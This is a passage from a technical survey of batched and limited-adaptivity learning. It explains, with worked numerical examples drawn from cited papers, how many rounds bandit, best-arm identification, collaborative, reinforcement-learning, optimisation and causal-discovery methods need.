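1. It tests both arms briefly.
2. It uses the leader for about (log T)² trials, which costs nothing if the leader is the better arm and fixes its average precisely.
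3. It returns to the other arm and tests it until the two averages are clearly different.
4. It commits to the arm with the higher average.

In stage 3 almost all the noise comes from one arm, so about half as many trials of the worse arm are enough. The constant also matters if the gap is known. The two-round plan above has regret of the right order, but its leading constant is eight times the best possible, according to Jin and colleagues' comparison.

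Ren, Jin and Xu (2024), in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits*, reduce the number of rounds to three. They study arms with known features, where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights are unknown. An ordinary list of arms is a special case. Their algorithm estimates the gaps with a small pilot in the first round, divides trials among the arms according to those estimates in the second, and uses the winner in the third. As T grows, the probability that three rounds are enough approaches 1. They also prove that on some problems, any asymptotically optimal algorithm needs at least three rounds on average.

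These results are consistent with the log T bound because they fix the gap first and then let T grow without limit. Once T is large enough, a pilot that uses a tiny fraction of T is enough to measure that gap. The log T bound fixes T first and then requires good performance at every gap, including those close to 1/√T. Jin and colleagues say their method still needs on the order of log T / log log T rounds to achieve that.

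The difference is large at realistic sizes. For a million trials, (log T)² is about 190, so stage 2 estimates the leader's average only to within about 0.07. If the true gap is 0.03, the batched policy stops testing after about 190 trials of the second arm and picks the worse arm more than a third of the time. It loses over 10,000 units on average, compared with about 230 from the formula for the sequential optimum. Ren and colleagues' pilot is even smaller. Their formula gives it eight trials for two ordinary arms when T is a million. Measuring a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 trials, and the formula reaches 400 only when T is about 10^17,000.

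If the first two rounds are inconclusive, Ren and colleagues' algorithm uses a fallback. One version of the fallback, in which later rounds start at a size of order log T and then double, meets both kinds of guarantee. The average number of rounds is of order log(1/Δ), which doesn't depend on T, and the maximum is of order log T. Starting from a round that can detect a gap near 1, it takes about seven doublings to detect a gap of 0.1 and about 20 to detect a gap of 0.001, which is 1/√T for a million trials. The algorithm therefore needs the full log T rounds only when the arms are very close.

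In their simulations, which included problems built to be difficult for standard methods, the algorithm finished in three rounds, with regret similar to that of a method that needed more than 100,000 updates. Three rounds can evidently be enough for particular problems at practical sizes. This is consistent with the log T bound, which only implies that using too few rounds leads to high regret for some gap.

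### Batched Thompson sampling

All the policies so far use T to set the round sizes or the strictness of their tests. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) gives a policy that does not need T. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and uses the arm with the highest draw. In the batched version, the learner updates those beliefs only between rounds.

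Each arm has a count that rises once for each stretch of play in which the arm appears, however many times the learner tries it in that stretch. A stretch ends when the learner switches to a different arm, and a round ends when one arm's count has grown by a set factor, for example doubled. As the learner becomes confident, it rarely switches, so the stretches become long and the rounds very long.

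The regret is of order log T for fixed gaps and √(KT log T) in the worst case. With doubling, the policy uses at most 40 rounds for two arms and a million trials. On a fixed problem, the average number of rounds is of order K log log T, because a worse arm gets about log T trials and its count can double only about log log T times.

Not knowing T also affects the worst-case answer from the previous section. A learner can guess T and restart with a larger guess whenever it runs out of trials, but Kalkanlı and Özgür point out that for minimax policies this either pushes regret well above √T or raises the number of rounds to order log T. The log log T figure therefore depends on the learner knowing in advance roughly how many trials it will run.

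## Rounds needed when only the final choice matters

A learner with unlimited trials can find the best arm in one round. The skin-cream company, for example, could test all its formulas at once and choose the one with the highest average.

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best arm leads every other arm by at least Δ. After t trials of each arm, the probability that a given inferior arm has a higher average than the best one is at most e^(−tΔ²/2). This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected values. With K arms, the probability that any inferior arm comes out ahead is less than K times as large. To keep it below δ, the learner needs

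t = (2/Δ²) × ln(K/δ)

trials of each arm. For 1,000 formulas, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 1,980 trials per formula, or two million in all. If the gap is 0.01, the total rises to about 200 million. A longer list has much less effect on the number of trials per formula, which is about 3,360 if there are a million formulas and the gap is 0.1.

A learner that doesn't know the gap can't choose t this way, but it can aim for an arm within ε of the best and replace Δ with ε in the formula. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Maiti, Xu and Jamieson, 2026) uses this one-round plan as the baseline for measuring how much adaptivity helps.

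Further rounds therefore save trials but are not necessary. The saving is small if every inferior arm trails the best by the same Δ. The best sequential methods then need on the order of (K/Δ²) × ln(1/δ) trials, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(K/δ). For a million arms and a 5% chance of error, this reduces the logarithmic factor from 16.8 to 3.0, ignoring constants. The saving is much larger when most arms are plainly bad, because a learner can drop each of them after a few trials.

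Relationships between the arms can also increase the saving from adaptivity. Maiti and colleagues study arms that combine d settings, where the reward is a weighted sum of the settings with unknown weights. For several natural sets of combinations, such as every setting being either high or low, adaptivity saves only a logarithmic factor. But for a set they construct from k separate families with d settings each, a simple one-round plan needs on the order of kd²/ε² trials, while an adaptive learner needs about (kd + d²)/ε². With 100 families of 100 settings, these differ by a factor of 50. The adaptive learner first estimates how good the best option in each family is, which takes fewer trials than finding that option, and then searches only the most promising family.

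### Five rounds for any realistic number of arms

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how the number of trials falls with each extra round when the learner knows a lower bound on the gap. With M rounds, their algorithm finds the best arm using on the order of

(K/Δ²) × (log⁽ᴹ⁾ K + log(1/δ))

trials, where log⁽ᴹ⁾ K is the logarithm of K taken M times, counted as 1 if it falls below 1. In base 2 it shrinks quickly:

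| Rounds (M) | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 | K = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

log* K, pronounced "log star", is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to bring K down to 1 or less. For 65,536 arms the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4. It is 5 for every larger K up to 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that, on any realistic input, five rounds are enough to achieve the optimal worst-case number of trials to within a constant factor.

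Earlier methods dropped half the arms in each round, so they needed 16 rounds for 65,536 arms. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can drop a larger share with each round because, as fewer arms remain, the learner can run more trials on each one and get more accurate averages.

For a million arms, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their formulas give 3.8 billion trials for one round, using natural logarithms. With two rounds, the learner tests every arm about 1,540 times, keeps the best 72,000 and tests each of those about 3,390 times, for a total of 1.8 billion. Three rounds take 1.9 billion because the algorithm keeps more arms after the first round and has to divide its error allowance further.

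The matching lower bound uses a problem where one arm is better by Δ than the others, which are identical. Identifying one arm out of K takes log K bits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a first-round trial yields, on average, at most on the order of Δ²/K bits, since most trials go to the identical arms. With only about K/Δ² trials in total, the first round leaves a large pool of candidates, and the learner faces nearly the same problem with one round fewer. Repeating the argument shows that about log* K rounds are necessary. However, the bound is divided by M⁴, where M is the number of rounds, and this factor is already 16 for two rounds. The bound therefore establishes how the number of rounds grows but is too weak to rule out that two or three rounds are enough for a real list of arms.

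### Arms in layers

A budget of K/Δ² allows enough trials to test every arm as if it were the closest rival. A stricter standard is to use only about as many trials as the arms at hand require, which is roughly

H = sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms

where Δᵢ is the gap of arm i. The best sequential methods achieve this up to logarithmic factors. Doing so in few rounds is hard when the arms come in layers, as Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed.

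Suppose there are 4¹⁰ arms, about a million. Of these, 786,432 are worse than the best by 1/2, 196,608 by 1/4, 49,152 by 1/8, and so on down to three that are worse by 1/1,024. Each layer has half the gap and a quarter of the arms of the one before, so each contributes the same amount to H, about 3.1 million trials, and the ten layers total about 31 million.

The learner doesn't know which arms belong to which layer. In a single round it would have to test every arm about a million times to distinguish the best from the last three. With more rounds, it can remove some layers in each and concentrate on the survivors. Taking 1/Δ² trials as enough to expose an arm, and leaving out logarithmic factors, gives these totals:

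| Rounds | Layers removed per round | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 5 | 2.1 billion |
| 5 | 2 | 84 million |
| 10 | 1 | 42 million |

A second round reduces the total by a factor of about 500. Getting close to 31 million takes nearly one round per layer, and the number of layers grows like log K. If the learner may exceed H by a logarithmic factor, it can remove several layers at a time and needs only about log K / log log K rounds.

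### Many agents and few exchanges

Tao and colleagues measure how much time a learner loses by having few rounds. In their setting, P agents each run one trial per unit of time and share their results only between rounds. The *speedup*, which is at most P, is the time one agent working alone needs divided by the time the group needs to reach the same probability of error, in the worst case over problems.

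With a fixed time budget and M rounds, their algorithm achieves a speedup of

P^((M−1)/M)

up to logarithmic factors. In their count, M rounds contain M − 1 exchanges of results, so one batch of trials followed by a pooled decision counts as two rounds, the second of them empty. The number of cycles is therefore M − 1 here, as it is for regret.

| Rounds | Exchanges | Speedup with a million agents | Agents needed for a speedup of 1,000 |
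|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 6 | 5 | 100,000 | 3,980 |
| 14 | 13 | 373,000 | 1,700 |

The last column shows how agents can substitute for rounds. A group needs a million agents to work 1,000 times as fast as a single agent if it has only one exchange, but about 4,000 if it has five.

If there are more than P arms, the algorithm first divides them at random among the P agents, and each agent spends half the time budget finding the best arm in its share. This leaves at most P arms. The algorithm then divides the agents equally among the remaining arms and reduces the list by a factor of P^(1/M) at each exchange. With a million agents and M = 3, the list goes from a million arms to 10,000, then to 100, then to one.

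The speedup formula follows from the last of these steps. When 100 arms remain, each gets 10,000 agents. Distinguishing the top two may take on the order of H trials of each, and 10,000 agents can run those trials 10,000 times as fast as one. This version uses one more exchange than necessary, which Tao and colleagues remove by giving each arm to many agents at the start and keeping only the arms that enough of them choose.

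The speedups in the table come from the exponent alone. The proven speedup is smaller by a factor of ln(KTP)⁴, where T is the time a single agent would need. For 1,000 arms, a million agents and a T of 1,000, this factor is about 580,000. That is larger than every speedup in the table, so the theorem guarantees no speedup here, although the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

Tao and colleagues also prove that a speedup within logarithmic factors of P requires at least on the order of ln P / ln ln P rounds, which is about 5 for a million agents. Their algorithm achieves this speedup in ln P rounds, or about 14. The lower bound holds in this form only if P is at most √T, so for a million agents it requires a problem that would take one agent at least 10¹² trials.

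### How round elimination works

The proof of the lower bound applies *round elimination* to the layered arms. This argument turns a method with M rounds into one with M − 1 rounds for a smaller version of the same problem.

1. Take a method that finds the best arm in M rounds with few trials. All the arms look alike at the start, so most of them can get only a small number of trials in the first round.
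2. Those trials expose the worst layer but hardly distinguish the other layers from one another. Now tell the learner, free of charge, the exact value of every exposed arm and of the few arms it tested heavily. This can only help it.
3. The remaining arms form a layered problem with one layer fewer, and the learner has M − 1 rounds left. A good method for M rounds would therefore provide a good method for M − 1 rounds on the smaller problem, with slightly more error.
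4. Repeat this until no rounds remain. If there are still layers left, the learner has to pick one of many arms without testing any, and it will almost certainly be wrong. The method assumed in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

Agarwal and colleagues had used the same technique for a single good arm among identical ones. Tao and colleagues explain that the proof there guarantees only that about log K of K candidates remain after each round, so the step can be repeated only log* K times. With layers, each step loses only one layer, so it can be repeated many more times. Tao and colleagues had to prove each step for a whole class of layered problems, because the arms left after a round don't follow exactly the original pattern.

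Tao and colleagues use halving gaps as a simplification to explain the idea. In the full proof, the gap shrinks from layer to layer by a factor of at least (ln K)¹⁰⁰, which is about 10¹¹⁴ for a million arms. A million arms are therefore too few for even two layers. The theorem shows how the number of rounds grows with P but gives no minimum for any realistic number of agents.

### Agents who adapt within a round

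Tao and colleagues' agents can use their own results to change what they test during a round, which a batch does not allow. A laboratory that runs quick tests every day and meets its partners once a year can work like these agents, but a clinic that must wait six months for any outcome cannot.

Karpov and Zhang (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain which results carry over between batched learning and learning by a group of agents. The agents can imitate a batch by dividing its trials equally and ignoring their own results until the round ends. An algorithm for batches therefore also works for agents, and a lower bound on rounds for agents also applies to batches. Neither statement holds in reverse, because an agent can adapt to its own results during a round, while the trials in a batch are fixed before it starts.

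Letting agents adapt within a round helps most when there are many more arms than agents. Each agent can then work through its own share of the arms alone, so the number of rounds needed for nearly full speedup depends on the number of agents, P, and is at most about ln P. Tao and colleagues prove that if every trial in a round is fixed in advance, the number of rounds must grow with the number of arms, K, at least on the order of ln K / ln ln K.

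When there are fewer arms than agents, adapting within a round helps little. Tao and colleagues prove this by replacing an agent's results with tosses of a fair coin. In a fast method, each agent runs so few trials that the probability of any sequence of results from the coin is within a factor of two of its probability from the real arms. An agent would therefore make much the same choices if it were reacting to the coin tosses, so it could have made those choices in advance.

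### When the learner does not know how long the search will take

In the fixed-confidence version, where the learner has no time budget, the number of rounds depends on the gap between the best two arms.

An algorithm that Hillel and colleagues published in 2013 achieves, by Tao and colleagues' account, a speedup of about

P × Δ^(2/(M−1))

With 1,000 agents and a gap of 0.001, this speedup is 100 for seven rounds and about 500 for 21. The factor lost from full speedup has the same form as the factor T^(1/M) for regret on easy problems, with T replaced by 1/Δ², the number of trials the comparison needs. Nearly full speedup takes on the order of ln(1/Δ) rounds. Tao and colleagues prove that this many rounds are necessary, up to a factor of about ln ln P + ln ln(1/Δ).

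The proof uses a single coin, and the learner has to decide whether it lands heads more or less than half the time. The coin may be any one of a series, each closer to fair than the one before by a constant factor. A fast learner must finish quickly if it has the first coin, so its first round has to be short. That round is too short to settle the question for the second coin, or even to reveal which of the two coins the learner has. So with the second coin, the learner also ends its first round early and needs another. Each further coin in the series adds one more round.

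Knowing the right time budget avoids some of these rounds because the learner can infer from it roughly how hard the problem is. Tao and colleagues find that the fixed-time version needs fewer rounds whenever Δ is below 1/P. For example, with 1,000 agents and a gap of one in a million, ln P is about 7 and ln(1/Δ) is about 14.

Tuynman and Degenne make the value of such knowledge explicit for batches. They measure the difficulty of a problem by the number of trials it requires, and prove that the number of rounds grows roughly with the logarithm of

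difficulty of this problem / difficulty of the easiest problem on which the learner must still be efficient

If this ratio could be as high as a million, its natural logarithm could be as high as about 14. If the learner knows the difficulty to within a factor of 100, the logarithm is below 5. If it knows the difficulty exactly, the algorithm needs at most five rounds. Another algorithm, Tri-BBAI, always uses three rounds, but the bound on its number of trials holds only as the permitted probability of error approaches zero.

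### Fewer rounds when most arms are easy to rule out

A gap of 0.001 between the best two arms doesn't always require many rounds. Jin, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Breaking the log(1/∆2) Barrier*, found that the number of rounds needed can also depend on the other arms. They started from a form of successive elimination that gives each surviving arm about four times as many trials in each new round. This method needs about log₂(1/Δ) rounds, ignoring constants, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms.

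Jin and colleagues make the next round larger if the learner has just eliminated many arms. They estimate how many trials it took to rule those arms out and divide that many extra trials among the remaining arms. The learner has already needed about that many trials, so using that many again raises the total by at most a logarithmic factor.

In another example with 4¹⁰ arms, one inferior arm is worse than the best by 1/1,024 and the rest are worse by 1/2. Ruling out the arms that are worse by 1/2 takes about four trials per arm, or four million in all. Successive elimination would then give the last two arms 16 trials each, then 64, and so on. Jin and colleagues' method gives them two million each in the next round, more than the roughly one million needed to tell them apart. Leaving out constants, it finishes in two rounds instead of ten.

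With the constants from the proof, the difference is smaller: 11 rounds compared with 15 for successive elimination. But the 11 rounds remain enough as the number of arms K grows, as long as the smaller gap is 1/√K. With 4²⁰ arms, about 10¹², successive elimination would need 25 rounds.

In the layered problem, the new rule helps little. Eliminating a layer frees only enough trials to give each surviving arm a few times what the next layer needs, so the learner still works through the layers a few at a time. With only two arms, the rule makes no difference because there are no other arms to eliminate.

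Jin and colleagues compared their method with successive elimination on 1,000 simulated arms. Their method needed fewer rounds for the same number of trials when most arms were plainly bad, and performed about the same on layered arms. It also did better on ratings of 1,000 films, with each film as an arm. They ran each setting only ten times.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds. Tao and colleagues' bound for fixed confidence covers the worst case, which can occur with only two arms. Tuynman and Degenne's bound applies to each problem individually, but it weakens as the number of arms grows and as the largest gap becomes much larger than the smallest. In the example with one close rival among a million arms, it falls to a small constant.

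## When later experiments depend on earlier results

The round counts so far apply to a learner that has a complete list of arms at the start and can test any of them in the first round. Many research projects don't meet these conditions. A chemist working on a twelve-step synthesis can't test step seven until she has the product of step six, and she may not know until then which reagents step seven needs. In projects like this, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and running more experiments in parallel reduces that number only slowly.

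### How to tell whether a project is a list of arms

To check quickly whether the bandit theorems apply to a project, one can ask whether somebody could specify and run today the last experiment the project might need. A company comparing 20 skin-cream formulas could do this, so its project is a list of 20 arms and the theorems apply.

If the last experiment depends on the results of two earlier ones, each with three possible outcomes, it has nine versions, one for each combination of results. A learner that can run all nine straight away can treat them as nine arms. If the last experiment depends on eleven earlier ones with ten possible outcomes each, it has 10¹¹ versions. The theorems still hold for that many arms, but they are useless unless the number of trials is larger. When the number of arms K exceeds the number of trials T, the √(KT) regret rate exceeds T, and with gaps of at most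 1 a learner can't lose more than T even by choosing the worst arm every time.

A project can therefore be treated in practice as a list of arms if it has far fewer versions than trials and the learner can run those versions early. Some much longer lists are still manageable because their options are related.

### Ordered search

Suppose one of a million successive changes to a program introduced a fault, and an engineer wants to find out which. She can rebuild the program as it stood after any change and check for the fault. Because the changes are in order, each test rules out every change on one side of the one tested.

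With c tests in a round, she can divide the remaining candidates into c + 1 equal groups, and the results show which group contains the faulty change. After M rounds, N candidates have shrunk to N/(c + 1)^M, so the search takes

M = log N / log(c + 1)

rounds, rounded up. No plan does better in the worst case, since c tests can distinguish only c + 1 groups and the answer may lie in the largest. For a million candidates the formula gives:

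| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

The number of rounds depends on the number of tests per round, c, only through the logarithm of c + 1. To halve the number of rounds, the engineer has to square c + 1, which takes her from 9 tests per round to 99, or from 999 to 999,999.

When tests are noisy, the learner needs more of them but not more rounds. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, she can repeat it 25 times in the same round and take the majority result, which is wrong less than one time in a million.

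### A dependent chain

Suppose a project has 12 stages, and each experiment has ten possible outcomes, each of which calls for a different next experiment. Running one experiment at a time takes 12 rounds.

A learner can save rounds by running follow-up experiments before it knows which of them it will need. To complete two stages in one round, it runs the first experiment and all ten possible second ones, 11 trials in total. Three stages take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 trials. In general, with b possible outcomes per experiment, s stages take

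(b^s − 1)/(b − 1)

trials. Turning this round, a learner with w trials per round can complete s = log_b(1 + (b − 1)w) stages, rounded down, and a chain of D stages takes D/s rounds, rounded up.

| Trials per round | Stages per round | Rounds | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 6 | 66 |
| 111 | 3 | 4 | 444 |
| 1,111 | 4 | 3 | 3,333 |
| 111,111 | 6 | 2 | 222,222 |
| 111,111,111,111 | 12 | 1 | 111,111,111,111 |

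These are the smallest numbers that guarantee the stated progress. If the learner leaves out even one version of a follow-up experiment, that version may be the one needed after the earlier results. The number of rounds again depends on the number of parallel trials only through its logarithm, so going from 11 trials per round to 1,111 halves the number of rounds. The waste is also much greater than in the ordered search, because only 12 of the trials lie on the path the project takes.

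Predicting outcomes helps far more than running extra trials. If the chemist can guess each outcome correctly 90% of the time, she could run twelve experiments in one round, choosing each on the assumption that all her earlier guesses are right. On average, about seven of them would be the right experiments, and there is a 31% chance that all twelve would be. By comparison, eleven trials chosen without predictions guarantee only two stages.

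The formula assumes that the learner can run a later experiment early if it guesses which one to run. In the synthesis, step seven physically needs the product of step six, so guessing doesn't help unless the chemist can get that product some other way. Successive generations of AI models might also form such a chain, if each one is needed to build the next.

### Structured lists that still need few rounds

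If similar temperatures give similar results, a learner choosing from a range of temperatures needs about log log T rounds, as it does for an ordinary list of arms. The range contains infinitely many options, but a trial at one temperature also provides information about its neighbors.

Feng, Huang and Wang's *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* proves this for rewards that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning the average rewards of two options differ by no more than the distance between them. Their algorithm divides the range of options into cubes and gives each cube the same number of trials. It then drops every cube whose average reward is below the best cube's by at least four times the cube's width, and cuts the rest into smaller cubes for the next round. Halving the width each time takes on the order of log T rounds. Shrinking the cubes by a large factor at first and by smaller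 factors later takes only on the order of log log T rounds, and no algorithm can match the best sequential rate with fewer.

In a simulation with two settings and 80,000 trials, the faster schedule took four rounds. Its upper bound, using logarithms in base 2, is ten rounds, while the bound for simple halving is eight. At that size, the log log T bound is therefore still higher than the log T bound.

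Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, assume that a known formula, called a kernel, describes how closely the results at two settings are related. One of their examples is choosing settings for training a machine-learning model, where each trial trains a model and measures its accuracy. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the setting whose result is most uncertain. It can plan a whole round this way because the uncertainty depends on which settings are tried, not on the results. At the end of the round, it discards clearly inferior settings.

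Each round contains √(T × N) trials, where T is the total number of trials and N is the size of the previous round, or 1 for the first round. With 1,000 trials, the rounds contain 32, 179, 424 and 365 trials, the last being the remainder. Li and Scarlett prove that the number of rounds is never more than log₂ log₂ T + 1, with the double logarithm rounded up. For 1,000 trials, this upper limit is five.

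Their results for a fixed number of rounds show that if the function is rough, the learner does worse overall but needs fewer rounds to do as well as it can. Even a sequential learner does poorly on a rough function, so there is less to lose by having few rounds. For one common kernel with five settings and moderate smoothness, regret can't fall below about T^0.75 even with many rounds, and two rounds already achieve about T^0.8. With a million trials, regret with two rounds is about twice that minimum, compared with about 10 times the minimum for an ordinary list of arms.

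A few rounds are also enough for the linear contextual bandits that Zhang and colleagues studied, where each patient arrives with a set of measurements and a treatment's expected result is a weighted sum of them. They also compare two kinds of clinic. One enrols all the patients for a round before deciding how to treat them, and the other has to set its treatment rule before seeing who comes. With ten treatments, ten weights and many patients, knowing the measurements in advance can roughly halve the regret of a two-round plan but changes that of a four-round plan by at most about 15%, apart from constants and logarithms.

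Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, drop the weighted sum and assume only that each treatment's expected result changes smoothly with the measurements. Their algorithm sorts patients into groups with similar measurements and narrows the groups each round. Keeping the groups fixed loses at most logarithmic factors when the learner sees every result immediately, but with few rounds it increases the regret by a factor that grows as a power of T. If the groups narrow at the right speed, on the order of log log T rounds are again enough.

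### When the margin is unknown

In that problem, the two treatments may differ greatly for most patients and hardly at all for others. The *margin parameter*, α, describes how rare these near-ties are. The share of patients for whom the treatments differ by δ or less is at most of order δ^α, so a larger α means fewer near-ties.

A learner that sees each result immediately does not need to know α, but a learner with few rounds does. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, measure the effect of not knowing α by dividing the learner's regret by the best regret possible for someone who knows it. For any fixed number of rounds, this ratio grows as a power of T.

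Their formulas give numbers for a simple case with one measurement per patient, two rounds and a million patients. If the clinic knows that α is 1, its first round should have about 4,000 patients (T^0.6), and its regret is of the same order. But if one treatment is in fact much better for everyone, a handful of patients would have been enough to discover it, and the long first round adds thousands of units of unnecessary regret. If the clinic doesn't know which case it is in, its best compromise is a first round of about 28 patients (T^0.24). That is much too short if there are many near-ties, and longer than necessary if there are none. In both cases, regret is about 28 times what an informed clinic could achieve.

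A third round reduces this ratio to about 4. Once the number of rounds exceeds a constant multiple of log log T, the ratio no longer grows as a power of T, and only logarithmic factors remain. The figures of 28 and 4 use only the exponents and leave out a factor of M⁵ log T that the proofs allow. For two rounds that factor is over 400, so the figures are more useful for comparing two rounds with three than for predicting actual losses.

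As with an unknown gap between two ordinary arms, prior knowledge of the problem can take the place of a round.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each trial, called an *episode*, is a sequence of H steps. At each step, the learner observes the current state and chooses one of A actions, which affects the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. With batches, the learner runs many episodes with a fixed policy, then uses the results to choose the next policy.

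Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sets the length of every round in advance. With S states and T episodes, their algorithm matches the sequential regret rate, √(SAH³T), using on the order of H + log log T rounds. They also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only like √T, apart from powers of S, A and H, needs at least on the order of

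H/log_A(T) + log log T

rounds. The second term is the one for an ordinary list of arms.

The first term again comes from the dependent chain. The hard case contains a series of hidden sequences of correct actions, and the learner has to get through one before it can learn anything about the next. With T episodes, it can try every sequence of up to log_A(T) actions. For ten actions and a million episodes, that is six steps, so a task of 100 steps needs about 17 rounds, ignoring constants. With a billion episodes, it can try nine steps at a time and needs about 11 rounds.

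The algorithm's guarantee is much further from practical use than the lower bound suggests. One term in the regret bound does not depend on T, and for ten states, ten actions and 100 steps it is 10²⁷. Since no learner can lose more than 100 units per episode, the theorem guarantees nothing for fewer than about 10²⁵ episodes. The dependence on H is credible because the hidden sequences would slow down any algorithm.

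Earlier algorithms already changed policy only a few times, but they monitored results continuously to decide when to make each change. The episodes between two changes therefore could not run in parallel, so having few policy changes didn't mean having few rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that only has to produce a good policy at the end. Each round, which they call a deployment, counts as a cycle because the learner uses its results. Every deployment has the same number of episodes, N, which may grow only as a power of the problem's size and the required accuracy. A list of d numbers describes each combination of state and action.

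The answer depends on what the learner may do within a round. If it has to use a single deterministic policy for all N episodes, it needs on the order of dH rounds, because the problem has about dH independent directions to explore and one such policy explores only about one of them. If it can use different policies for different episodes, the lower bound falls to the order of

H/log_d(NH)

and Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H rounds. For 100 steps, ten features and a million episodes per round, these formulas give 1,000 rounds with deterministic policies and a minimum of about 13 with mixed ones. A million identical trials are worth little in a problem like this. The benefit of running them in parallel comes from trying different things.

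Huang and colleagues explain the dependence on H by an "information boundary". A learner without good information about one step can't find a policy that reliably explores much beyond it, so each round moves the boundary only a few steps forward. Their example is a medical treatment in several stages. If the early stages don't help, patients may drop out, leaving too few to show what works later. With an exponentially large N, the learner could avoid this problem by trying enough policies at once to cover all the possibilities, just as one round of 111 billion trials could finish the twelve-stage chain.

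You can't see this difficulty by counting episodes alone. Earlier work found that long tasks don't need many more episodes than one-step tasks, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the task.

Huang and colleagues also mention conditions under which fewer rounds might be enough, such as starting episodes in states spread over the whole task. A chemist who can buy the product of step six could start on step seven immediately, while colleagues work on the earlier steps. Access to intermediate stages may therefore shorten a research project more than adding parallel experiments at the first stage.

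### Optimization and causal discovery

Adjusting many continuous settings at once can also require many rounds. In convex optimization, the learner looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and each trial reveals the height and slope at one point. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, gets within ε of the minimum in about 1/ε² steps for a standard class of functions that may have sharp creases. Each step depends on the one before it, so the question is whether a few rounds of many simultaneous trials could replace them.

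In high dimensions this is impossible. Nemirovski (1994), in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, constructed functions for which running trials in parallel hardly helps. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, strengthened the result. They showed that if there are d settings and the number of trials per round is polynomial in d, gradient descent remains essentially optimal for up to about √d rounds, compared with about d^(1/3) from Nemirovski's construction. Gradient descent takes about 100 rounds to reach an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. The newer bound shows that this many rounds are necessary once there are about 10,000 settings, while the older bound requires about a million settings.

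The hard functions consist of many sloping pieces, each facing a different hidden direction. In high dimensions, a point chosen without knowing a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it, so even many trials reveal only the next piece or so. But with only two settings, a learner can cover the whole region with a grid of a few hundred points and finish in one round.

*Submodular maximization* is the problem of choosing a set of items when each addition is worth less the more items are already there, as when placing sensors whose areas overlap. The standard greedy method adds one item at a time, so choosing 1,000 sensors takes 1,000 rounds. *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) showed that about log n rounds can get close to a third of the best possible value, where n is the number of items on offer and each round may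 contain polynomially many trials. With fewer than about log n / log log n rounds, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/log n of the best value. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20, and the lower bound is about 5 rounds before constants. The hard case behind the lower bound arranges the items in hidden layers, much like the layered arms in best-arm identification, and the learner can uncover only about one layer per round.

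Causal discovery is the task of finding which variables influence which others. Suppose 999 variables form a chain, with influence spreading in both directions from one unknown starting variable. Ordinary data show which variables are neighbors but not where the chain starts. To find the start, a researcher has to intervene, setting the values of chosen variables and watching which neighbors respond. Each intervention shows on which side of the variable the starting point lies, so this is an ordered search. It takes 499 interventions in one round, a total of 43 over two rounds, 21 over three, or nine over nine rounds, with one in each.

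Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, prove a similar relationship for causal networks in general. They compare the number of interventions used with the smallest number that would confirm the network to someone who already knew it. With r rounds and n variables, the ratio is at most of order r × n^(1/r), for r up to about log n. For every r, there are networks on which no algorithm does better. As in the search for a faulty change, a researcher who can run enough interventions needs only one round, but interventions are expensive and additional rounds can reduce the number needed.

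### Rounds and memory

A learner that can't carry complete records from one round to the next may need many more rounds. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (March 2026) proves that a learner with W bits of memory needs on the order of K/W rounds to achieve near-optimal regret.

The proof uses a problem where half the arms succeed half the time and the rest never succeed. Any good arm might be slightly better than the others, so a learner that wants low regret in every such case has to be fairly likely to test each good arm many times. It also has to avoid testing the bad ones much. The list of arms it tests heavily therefore contains on the order of K bits of information about which arms are good. But the learner plans each round using only the W bits it brings into that round, so it can pass on at most (M − 1)W bits over M rounds. If (M − 1)W is much less than K, the learner can't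 have planned the right trials.

The paper also gives an algorithm that almost matches the bound. It stores the best arm so far, compares it with a block of other arms, then moves on to the next block. Its schedule for 1,001 arms and a billion trials is as follows.

| Challengers in memory at once | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 105 |
| 10 | 1,005 |

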